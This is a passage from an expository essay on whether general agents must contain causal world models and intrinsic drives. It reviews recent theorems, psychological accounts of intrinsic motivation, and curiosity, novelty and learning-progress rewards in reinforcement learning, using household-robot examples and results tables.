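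Richens and Everitt prove that enough questions of this kind reveal the causal graph of everything that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes, along with the graph's probabilities. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction is approximate. For small regret, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after any such change.

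The proof's most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with every mixture of these interventions, on every variable that matters, which no person or machine does. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer changes still has some causal knowledge, only less complete. The theorem also covers only "almost all" environments, because a variable might change the spread of the scores but not their average. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment. This is true of a diagnosis or the torch, but of very little else that a household robot does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment.

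A sceptic could object that the argument is nearly circular, since an agent that always decides correctly after an intervention would naturally know what interventions do. The torch example is indeed a roundabout way of asking the robot a $do$ question. But the amount of knowledge recovered is surprising, because one kind of decision, scored in one way, reveals causal relations between variables far upstream. I think the real disagreement is over whether general intelligence requires coping with arbitrary interventions at all.

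### Pursuing many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens and Everitt, now with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the fixed probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

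The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together. "Load the toaster, then press the lever, then fetch the butter" has three sub-goals, so its depth is 3. Goals can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot that has to repair a machine *or* alert an engineer must weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding one.

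The agent never randomises. Two numbers describe how good it is, the maximum goal depth $n$ and the failure rate $\delta$. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal where the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time.

The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is $P$, the estimate is off by at most

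$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A policy can reveal a probability. Suppose a toaster has a worn lever that catches on only some presses, and an observer wants to know the probability $P$ of a catch. The observer gives a robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then press the lever 100 times with at most $k$ catches, or raise its right arm and then press it 100 times with more than $k$ catches.

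The robot's first movement commits it to one of the alternatives. After that, skill makes no difference, because we assume the robot can always get back to the toaster, and the lever catches at random with a fixed probability. The robot can improve its chances only by picking the likelier alternative at the start, and which one is likelier depends on $P$. The observer asks about each $k$ in turn and notes the $k$ at which the robot changes arms. For $P = 0.5$, the chances are as follows.

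| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ catches | Chance of more than $k$ catches | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.028 | 0.972 | right |
| 49 | 0.460 | 0.540 | right |
| 50 | 0.540 | 0.460 | left |
| 60 | 0.982 | 0.018 | left |

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to change arms at exactly $k = 50$. Raising the left arm at $k = 49$ would give it a 0.460 chance of success, but it needs at least 90% of 0.540, which is 0.486. The observer therefore estimates $P$ as 50/100. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has to change arms somewhere between 48 and 52. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the observer all the transition probabilities.

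Each press uses two sub-goals, one for pressing the lever of the loaded toaster and one for the outcome, and the arm movement adds one more. A hundred presses therefore make a goal of depth 201. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{200 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.053$$

At depth 51, which allows 25 presses, the figure is about 0.105. The actual error for this toaster is zero. The guarantee is loose here because the same formula has to cover every probability and every failure rate.

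Longer goals can make up for poor performance. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but does so for all goals up to depth 2,001, its choices still reveal a probability of 0.5 to within 0.05. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about rare events, even those its owner may care about most. Suppose the toaster catches fire on one press in 200. It will more likely than not (61%) get through 100 presses without a fire, so a competent robot makes the same choices in the arm test as a robot that thinks fires are impossible.

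Agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. A second theorem in the paper covers an agent that always chooses the action most likely to bring about a desired state at the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each target. If all actions have the same outcome probabilities, every choice is optimal, whatever those probabilities are. An observer therefore can't estimate the probabilities, even roughly, from the agent's choices.

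The paper also reports an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of data. Using goals of depth up to 50, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a mean error of 0.157 for the agents with the least data and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, the agents already had an explicit world model and planned with it. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the extraction method, but it doesn't show that an agent built without a model acquires one.

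### Randomness, hidden states and uneven performance

Real agents often randomise, see only part of their surroundings and do badly at some tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. Above that, an agent could choose an arm by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is a little weaker, with the maximum error for the toaster at depth 201 rising from 0.053 to about 0.079. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, much simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternative sequences.

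The extension to hidden states holds even for an agent that sees nothing, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. A robot with its camera covered could raise an arm, then move at random, and it would eventually press the lever 100 times without noticing. The robot needs knowledge only to choose which arm to raise. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be a good strategy.

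*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Nayebi also assumes low regret only on average over the tests, so the agent may fail badly at some of them. If an outcome has a 90% chance, an agent that bets the wrong way a fraction $w$ of the time has a regret of about $0.89w$, measured as a share of the best achievable success rate. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about outcomes whose probability is far from 50%. When the agent observes everything, this again yields approximate transition probabilities, but longer goals no longer make up for poor performance, because the part of the error bound that comes from regret doesn't depend on goal length.

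Nayebi proves that the agent needs a memory when there are hidden states. Suppose the robot is looking at a closed fridge. In one case it saw the owner put milk in, so the chance of finding milk is 90%. In the other it saw the owner finish the carton, so the chance is 10%. The camera image is the same in both. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the cases will win half of its bets on average, when it could have won 90%. A robot with low enough regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes them.

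But an observer learns less from the bets than from the arm test. A robot that gives the milk a 60% chance and a robot that gives it 90% both bet on milk. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting of this kind does not, in general, determine the agent's probabilities. An observer can recover them by offering the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with known odds. Nayebi concludes more broadly that what an agent must contain depends on what the tasks test. If no task depends on the contents of the fridge, no theorem can show that a capable robot keeps track of them.

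### How causal the model has to be

The models in these theorems are causal in the sense that matters for planning, because they predict the results of the agent's own actions. Nayebi shows that in fully observed environments, the recovered probabilities approximate the effects of interventions, as long as choosing an action amounts to intervening. These probabilities don't generally determine counterfactuals, such as whether the lever would have caught on this occasion if the robot had pressed harder.

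They can also leave open how the parts of the environment affect each other. If the robot can control the fan and the lamp only through a main breaker that cuts the power to both, it can plan perfectly without knowing whether the lamp gets its power through the fan or the fan through the lamp. But if an electrician removes the fan, the robot needs to know, because the lamp stops working if it got its power through the fan. *General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

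So premise 2 has good support, but how much causal knowledge an agent needs depends on what "general competence" includes. An agent pursuing long and varied goals in a stable environment must know what its actions do. If it must also cope with arbitrary changes, it needs to know the mechanisms behind them too.

It is unclear how far either conclusion applies to a real kitchen. A robot can't return to the state before it broke a glass, the lever wears out as the robot presses it, and nobody can list all the states of a flat. These facts violate the assumptions of the 2025 theorem, although they don't make it easier to act well without a model.

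### Brooks's objection and implicit models

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* that the world is its own best model. According to *General agents contain world models*, he held that all intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action, without the agent learning an explicit representation of the world. At the time, engineers often designed such representations by hand and put them into their programs.

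He has a point about much of what a robot does. The robot doesn't have to remember whether the kettle is on if it can look, and the theorem about immediate goals shows that an agent can sometimes act perfectly without a model. But looking only shows the robot what is happening now and in view. It can't see how often the lever will catch in the next 100 presses, or whether there is milk in a closed fridge.

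The theorems also don't require an explicit world model, the kind that Brooks rejected. An explicit model is a separate component that predicts future states, like the one in Dreamer, and the agent or an engineer can query it directly. An implicit model is information about the environment contained in whatever produces the agent's choices. Zhu notes that by this definition, even an ordinary policy can count as containing a model. The theorems prove only that the agent contains this information, not that it uses the information to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

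Whether this counts as a "model" is debatable. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem, but most people would hesitate to say that the table understands how toasters work. Cifuentes's count shows that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a general agent is unlikely to be built this way. Something more compact has to generate the answers, which is a reason to expect a structure that works like a model, though not a proof.

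### What follows for the rival approaches

The theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, however it came to do so. A policy trained on external reward contains a world model if it meets the conditions, and so does a pretrained network that acts. This makes premise 4 harder to defend. A critic has to show that the system fails at long and varied goals, or fails when its environment changes. Pointing out that engineers never gave the system a world model isn't enough, because it may have acquired one in training.

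*General agents contain world models* concludes that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and takes this as a reason to build explicit models. The first claim is right if it means that a general agent must contain a world model. But that doesn't rule out producing such an agent through model-free training. Explicit models may still be easier to learn, use or inspect, but experiments would have to show this.

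The theorems also don't guarantee that reward will produce the model. Richens and Everitt argue that training on reward across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent still can't learn it if the training data fit more than one causal model. The robot still couldn't learn the model after a year of watching the fan and the lamp, however large the reward for the right answer.

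The variety of rewards also matters, because competence at many different tasks requires a detailed world model, but an agent can be perfect at one task and contain very little of one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural and study an agent that is optimal for one ordinary reward. If an observer initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities, learning the agent's policy provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

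None of the theorems is about curiosity. The closest is Nayebi's result that agents facing changing circumstances that call for opposite decisions need a lasting internal variable to track which circumstances hold. Nayebi compares this variable to an emotion, but it need not give the agent any drive to explore. Keller and colleagues, who include Nayebi, cite the theorems as a reason to care about world models and treat how an agent builds one as a matter for experiments. In the 20-state environment, random movement provided all the data the agents needed. But random movement would be a very slow way to learn about a kitchen, so an inner drive could still matter a great deal there.

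## What makes a motivation intrinsic

According to premise 3, informative action needs a drive generated inside the agent, but "inside" can mean several things. Suppose the household robot's own computer checks the worktop every evening and awards the point. This reward comes from inside the robot in one sense, although the owner chose the task. If an engineer instead programs the robot to seek surprising events, the drive concerns the robot's own knowledge, but the robot did not choose it either. Judging whether a drive is intrinsic therefore requires asking separately where its signal arises, what the signal measures and who chose it.

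### From monkeys to robots

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, traces the term to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. The leading theory of the time, Clark Hull's, had trouble explaining this. It held that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through things the animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. But hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and some endured electric shocks to reach one. Learned association explains this poorly, because children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food. A learned reward also loses its appeal if the original reward stops following it, whereas exploration keeps its appeal.

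Some psychologists extended Hull's list of drives with a drive to explore or a drive to manipulate things. Robert White objected in 1959 that these urges work differently from hunger, which signals a disturbed bodily balance and stops once the animal has restored it. He proposed a general urge to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which is active in "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis" (quoted in Barto, 2012, *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*). Barto also describes a 1957 experiment in which rats could choose between two loops of a runway, one with a more complex pattern on its walls. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop later spent most of their time in the more complex one, but rats rarely switched the other way. The experimenters concluded that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to, and that they come to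 prefer more complexity as they learn.

Psychologists now usually define intrinsic motivation as doing something for its inherent satisfaction, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separate outcome. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, warn that this distinction is different from the one between internal and external motivation. A child who does maths homework to avoid punishment has an extrinsic and external motivation. A child who does it to get a dream job one day has an extrinsic but internal motivation. A child who does it because they enjoy maths has an intrinsic motivation.

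An engineer cannot program a robot with "inherent satisfaction" without defining it. In an earlier paper, *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007), Oudeyer and Kaplan criticised psychologists' accounts as impossible to put into practice and sometimes inconsistent. They found a better starting point in the work of Daniel Berlyne, who noticed in the 1960s that novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity all depend on comparing pieces of information, such as what someone expected and what they then saw. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on such comparisons, whatever the information means. Under this definition, a robot that seeks surprising sensor readings of any kind is intrinsically motivated, but one that seeks the reading for "battery full" is not.

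Intrinsic drives can be sorted by what the agent compares. With a knowledge-based drive, the agent compares its predictions with what happens. With a competence-based drive, it compares a goal it set itself with what it achieved. With a morphological drive, it compares signals that arrive at the same moment. For example, such a drive might reward a robot when many of its sensors and motors vary together.

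The categories are not firm. Oudeyer and Kaplan class empowerment as a knowledge-based drive, whereas Keller and colleagues class it as a competence-based one. The definition also covers a drive to seek familiar, predictable situations, which typically would not make an agent explore. So even if premise 3 is true, not every intrinsic motivation will work.

### Four hard cases

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a 2026 review, offers a more formal criterion. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the agent's state and action, while an intrinsic reward also depends on its policy. The robot's point for a clear worktop is worth the same on the hundredth evening as on the first, whereas a reward for unusual actions shrinks as those actions become habits. Taken literally, the criterion is too narrow because it excludes rewards for prediction errors, which depend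 on the agent's world model and not directly on its policy. But it does capture the fact that most intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns.

The review also accepts that an extrinsic reward can arise inside the agent and gives electrical stimulation of the brain as an example. The following cases show that knowing where a signal is located is little help in answering the other two questions.

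| Drive | Where the signal arises | What it measures | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | The body | Bodily state | Evolution |
| Curiosity bonus | The agent's software | The agent's knowledge | An engineer |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | The training software | Success by the raters' standards | Developers and raters |
| Sub-goal of a language model | The model | Progress on the user's task | The model |

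Hunger is the most disputed case. It is intrinsic under a broad definition that includes any drive computed from an agent's internal state. Oudeyer and Kaplan exclude it because a signal about food has a fixed meaning. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* describes a similar proposal by Gianluca Baldassarre, in which extrinsic motivations depend on needs detected in the body, and intrinsic ones on skills and knowledge detected in the brain. The paper points out that this proposal gives no explicit role to how an animal judges its surroundings. Barto separates the "vegetative" parts of an agent's internal state from the "informational" parts, such as memories and beliefs, which he connects with novelty and surprise.

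The narrower definition suits premise 3 better. Many built-in values give a robot goals of its own, but lead it to experiment only if it doesn't know how to reach them. For example, a robot penalized for a low battery has no reason to investigate anything if it already knows where its charger is.

The curiosity bonus is intrinsic because of what it measures, even though an engineer wrote it. Companies that train language models often ask people to rate answers, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the ratings so that it can score new answers without a person present. This score is internal to the training software, but it is an extrinsic reward because it measures how well an answer meets a standard that other people set.

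The sub-goal is the only drive in the table that the agent chose for itself, but it is also extrinsic. Suppose the owner asks for tea, and the language model controlling the robot decides to find out which of three unmarked switches powers the kettle. If the owner cancels the tea, the model has no further reason to test the switches. Oudeyer and Kaplan discuss a similar case, in which a child who loves tennis but dislikes cycling cycles to the tennis court. The wish to cycle is internal but extrinsic, and the child would stop cycling if the court closed. An agent with a competence-based drive also sets its own goals, but its reward depends on how the attempt goes, for instance on whether the agent is getting better at it, rather than on what the goal is useful for.

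This case is a problem for premise 3 because testing the switches is the kind of informative action that is supposed to need an intrinsic drive. Berlyne had already accepted that extrinsic motivation can make people explore, as when they look for information to solve a practical problem. The premise can therefore hold at most for information the agent does not need for its current task.

### Where rewards come from

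Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show an agent receiving reward from its environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that this is seriously misleading as a picture of an animal. When an animal eats an apple, the animal's brain, not the apple, produces the reward signal, and the signal's strength depends on how hungry the animal is. The "agent" in the diagrams corresponds only to the part of the animal that learns from reward, but the part that produces the reward is also inside the animal. All reward is then internal, so the location of the signal cannot distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation.

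Evolution decides which reward functions animals have. An animal inherits a reward function, learns from it during its life, and leaves more or fewer descendants as a result. The optimal reward function is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

where $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function $r$ in a randomly drawn environment, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The candidates for $r$ include a reward for fitness itself, so the optimal reward can never produce less fitness than that one. To find out whether it can produce more, Singh, Lewis and Barto tried out thousands of reward functions on simulated agents.

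In the first experiment, the agents lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added one point of fitness and water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. The 3,240 reward functions gave different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was. Every function that beat the best reward based only on eating penalized thirst, but if avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agents did not eat often enough.

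The second experiment put the food in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agents did in that time could add to their fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

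The later paper by Singh and colleagues describes an even larger effect. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when they were in the same place. It planned with a learned world model that used only the current observation, so the model kept predicting food where the agent had eaten before. The reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for taking an action the agent had not recently taken in that place. The table shows averages over 200 simulated lives of 10,000 steps.

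| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent with the best reward had the same kind of faulty world model as the agent that almost starved. The novelty reward made up for the fault by sending the agent down corridors it had not visited recently.

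Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. In the experiment with the boxes, the agents did not live long enough to learn the best policy, and in the corridors they could not see what they needed to know. With unlimited time, a stable environment and an adequate view of it, a reward for fitness alone would be enough. Singh and colleagues also cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that someone who fully understood the causal structure of the world would leave the most descendants if that were all they wanted. A causal model and an inner drive can therefore partly replace each other, with the drive most useful while the model is poor, which complicates the view that general intelligence needs both.

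These experiments show that a reward for play or novelty can serve an unrelated goal, but not that evolution or learning would produce such a reward. The researchers chose the features that a reward could depend on, and the search only set their values. The worlds were also tiny. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) instead lets rewards evolve in a simulated population. Rewards for movement became smaller when food was sparser or periodically moved, and evolution stopped when there was too much food.

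On this account, intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in how directly the behavior they drive contributes to evolutionary success. Eating contributes directly, while the link from childhood play is long and uncertain. Barto compares this to applied and basic research, which can be hard to tell apart by watching what a scientist does on a given day. The account also explains why the usual examples of intrinsic motivation involve novelty and surprise. Evolution can only build in rewards for things that stay the same over many generations, and novelty and surprise depend on an animal's memory and expectations, which are among the things that change least.

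### The designer's reward under another name

A sceptic can object that an artificial agent has no intrinsic motivation, because an engineer wrote the curiosity bonus, expected it to be useful, and probably adjusted it until it was. On this view, a robot that explores out of curiosity is doing what its designer rewards, just as it is when it tidies the kitchen.

If a drive's origin determined whether it was intrinsic, people would have no intrinsic motivation either, since nobody chooses to be born curious. A sceptic can correctly point out that an engineer has a purpose in mind and evolution does not, but it is hard to see why that purpose would change what the robot does or learns.

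A curiosity bonus is engineered, like other rewards, but it also applies to tasks the designer never listed. The 2026 review gives the example of an engineer who rewards a robot for washing dishes, with extra points for delicate glasses and deductions for noise and wasted energy. If the robot moves to a student canteen with no delicate glasses, that reward no longer fits. A reward for learning what the robot's actions do would need no change. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* likewise describes intrinsic motivation as an engineered reward that does not depend on knowing the particular tasks in advance.

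Keller and colleagues provide evidence that such a reward can be useful for tasks that aren't part of its definition. They let agents explore, then tested them on tasks the agents had not yet practised. On 25 simulated movement tasks, many of the 24 motivations produced agents that did as well as agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the best agent reached 51% of the task-trained agents' performance.

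But an engineer can still build knowledge of the task into an intrinsic reward without naming the task. The best motivation varied by environment in these experiments, so choosing a bonus by its test scores uses knowledge of the tests. The choice of sensors can have the same effect. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow an intrinsic reward to use only some of a robot's sensors. If a robot is curious only about what the camera above the stove shows, the engineer has already partly directed it toward cooking.

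So the sceptic is right about who chose the drive, but intrinsic and extrinsic drives still differ by degree in what they measure. The less of a drive an engineer would have to rewrite for a new task, the more intrinsic it is. In this sense, premise 3 is a claim about information that no current task requires. If an owner asks only for tea, the robot has a reason to find the kettle's switch, but none to find out what the other two switches do.

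## How curiosity, novelty and empowerment are computed, and what they achieve

If an engineer wants the robot to try the other two switches anyway, the robot needs a reward for finding things out. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward as

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}_t$$

where $r^{\text{ext}}_t$ is the reward for the task, $r^{\text{int}}_t$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Before anyone has given the robot a task, the first term is zero. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the policy on the total. The drives below differ only in how they compute $r^{\text{int}}_t$.

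### Prediction error and the noisy television

The simplest drive rewards the agent for being wrong about what happens next. A common version is

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \hat\phi(s_t, a_t) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a list of numbers summarising the next state and $\hat\phi(s_t, a_t)$ is the agent's prediction of that list. In one training step, the robot presses a switch, predicts the result and observes what happens. The squared difference is its reward. The learning algorithm then makes the policy more likely to choose actions that earned a high reward, and trains the predictor on the new observation so that the same error will be smaller next time. A switch that always works the same lamp soon earns nothing, and the robot moves on.

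In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber built agents that were rewarded for prediction error. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he calls this approach optimistic because it assumes that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high.

A television can show why this assumption fails. Suppose the robot finds a remote control that switches to one of eight channels at random. The best possible predictor gives each channel a probability of 1/8. If we measure error as surprise, in bits, every press costs the predictor

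$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = 3 \text{ bits}$$

and no amount of practice reduces this. A robot rewarded for prediction error can therefore earn 3 bits a press for ever by sitting in front of the television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It arises because the reward mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and does not.

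### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's solution, from 1991, was to reward the improvement of the predictor instead of its error. His later formula is

$$r^{\text{int}} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

where $h$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that the predictor $p$ needs to encode it. In one training step, the agent acts, adds the result to its history, updates its predictor, and scores the old and new versions on the same history. The reward is the number of bits saved.

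Compare the remote with an unmarked switch that always controls the same one of eight devices. Suppose the robot's predictor gives the right device a probability of 1/8 before the first press, 1/4 before the second, 1/2 before the third, and nearly 1 after that. The table gives the surprise at each press and the progress, which is how much the surprise at that same result falls once the predictor is updated.

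| Press | Surprise, switch | Progress, switch | Surprise, remote | Progress, remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 bits | 0 |

After 100 presses, the reward for surprise totals 300 bits for the remote and 6 for the switch. The reward for progress totals 0 bits for the remote and 3 for the switch.

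A learner could make the past look more predictable by memorising which channels came up. One of Schmidhuber's measures prevents this by counting the length of the whole program that reproduces the history. A list of 100 random channels takes about 300 bits however the robot stores it, but a short rule about the switch can replace any number of observations.

Scoring two predictors on a lifetime of data is slow, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Hou and colleagues avoid this with a second network, which learns how large an error the previous version of the predictor would make in a given situation. The reward is

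$$r^{\text{int}}_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where $g(o_t, a_t)$ is that expected old error and $\varepsilon_t$ is the current predictor's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the predictor has learned nothing, and that the information gained never exceeds a fixed multiple of the reward. They describe the reward as rising steadily with information gain, but the theorem is weaker than that, because a large reward could still go with a small gain.

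In one test, a handwritten 0 always led to the same picture and a handwritten 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The progress reward fell to about zero for both within 150 steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it needed about 400 steps, during which its rewards would have drawn an agent towards the random digits.

### Disagreement as information gain

Another way to ignore the television is to train several predictors and see where they differ. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) proposed using the variance of their predictions as the reward:

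$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \mu_k(s_t, a_t) - \bar\mu \right)^2$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction of all $K$ models. The models start from different random weights, so their predictions differ on inputs they have not been trained on. The predictions converge as the models train on the same observations.

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, derive this reward as an approximation of expected information gain, or how much the next observation should reveal about the correct model $w$:

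$$I(s_{t+1}; w \mid s_t, a_t) = H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - H(s_{t+1} \mid w, s_t, a_t)$$

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the correct model. For the remote, both are 3 bits, so the expected gain is 0. For the untested switch, the first term is also 3 bits, but the second is 0 because a robot with the correct model would know which device comes on. The expected gain is therefore 3 bits.

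With real networks, this works only after the models have trained on enough data. Each model then predicts the average of the eight channels, so their predictions agree. Until then, the models average different samples and their predictions differ, so the television can still distract the robot.

Plan2Explore, an agent built by Sekar and colleagues, repeats a cycle of training and exploration. It trains a Dreamer world model and five small predictors on all the data so far, then trains an exploration policy inside the world model to reach situations where the five predictions will disagree. It then runs this policy in the real environment and adds the results to its data. Training the policy inside the world model lets the agent look for novelty in advance, whereas most earlier agents measured the novelty of a situation only after reaching it, when it was no longer new. A version of Plan2Explore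 that could plan at most one step beyond its past experience did worse.

The agent explored by controlling simulated bodies, with camera images as input and no task reward. Sekar and colleagues then gave it a reward function and had it train a new policy entirely inside its world model. It performed almost as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward throughout training, and did better than that agent at making a one-legged body hop.

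Another of their experiments bears more directly on premise 3. They trained a Dreamer agent to make a cheetah-like body run forward, then used its data for three other tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The agent did about as badly on these tasks as one that had collected its data by moving at random. Plan2Explore did well at all four. So the reward for one task produced data that were useful for little else, which fits the theoretical result that an agent can be perfect at one task and contain very little of a world model.

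The same signal can also improve perception. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model's curiosity signal to help steer a policy towards experiences that improve a separate vision model.

### Novelty and Montezuma's Revenge

A robot can also explore without predicting anything, by going where it has rarely been. If the number of possible states is small, it can count its visits and use the reward

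$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Each training step adds one to the count and updates the policy with the new reward.

Counting fails with a camera, because almost every image is slightly different from all earlier ones. One alternative is to store past states as lists of features and measure how far the new state is from the ones most like it:

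$$r^{\text{int}} = \lVert \phi(s) - \phi^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $\phi^{(k)}$ is the $k$th nearest stored state. In one training step, the agent encodes what it sees, finds this neighbour in memory, receives the distance to it as a reward and stores the new state. The agent therefore gets little reward for looking around a room it remembers well, but a lot for opening a cupboard for the first time.

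Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, needs no memory of individual states. It uses a network $f$ with random weights that never change, and a second network $\hat f$ that learns to copy its output:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

At each step, the agent passes the new image through both networks, takes the squared difference between their outputs as its reward, and trains the second network to reduce that difference. The random network's output has no meaning, but the second network matches it accurately only for images similar to those it was trained on, so the error measures unfamiliarity. Randomness in what happens next doesn't matter, because the second network has to process only the image that appeared. The eight channels stop being rewarding once the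 robot has seen them all often enough. Static is harder to learn because the screen never shows exactly the same picture twice.

Neither the counts nor the two networks predict what an action will do. So an agent can have a drive to explore without a world model, and the reverse is also possible.

Hou and colleagues tested several of these rewards on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the car had an extra control that froze it in place and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the state space the car visited, averaged over five runs.

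| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

The noise almost stopped the agent that sought prediction errors from exploring. Exploration fell least for the agent that sought learning progress, but without noise that agent explored less than the one that sought disagreement. Its lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs.

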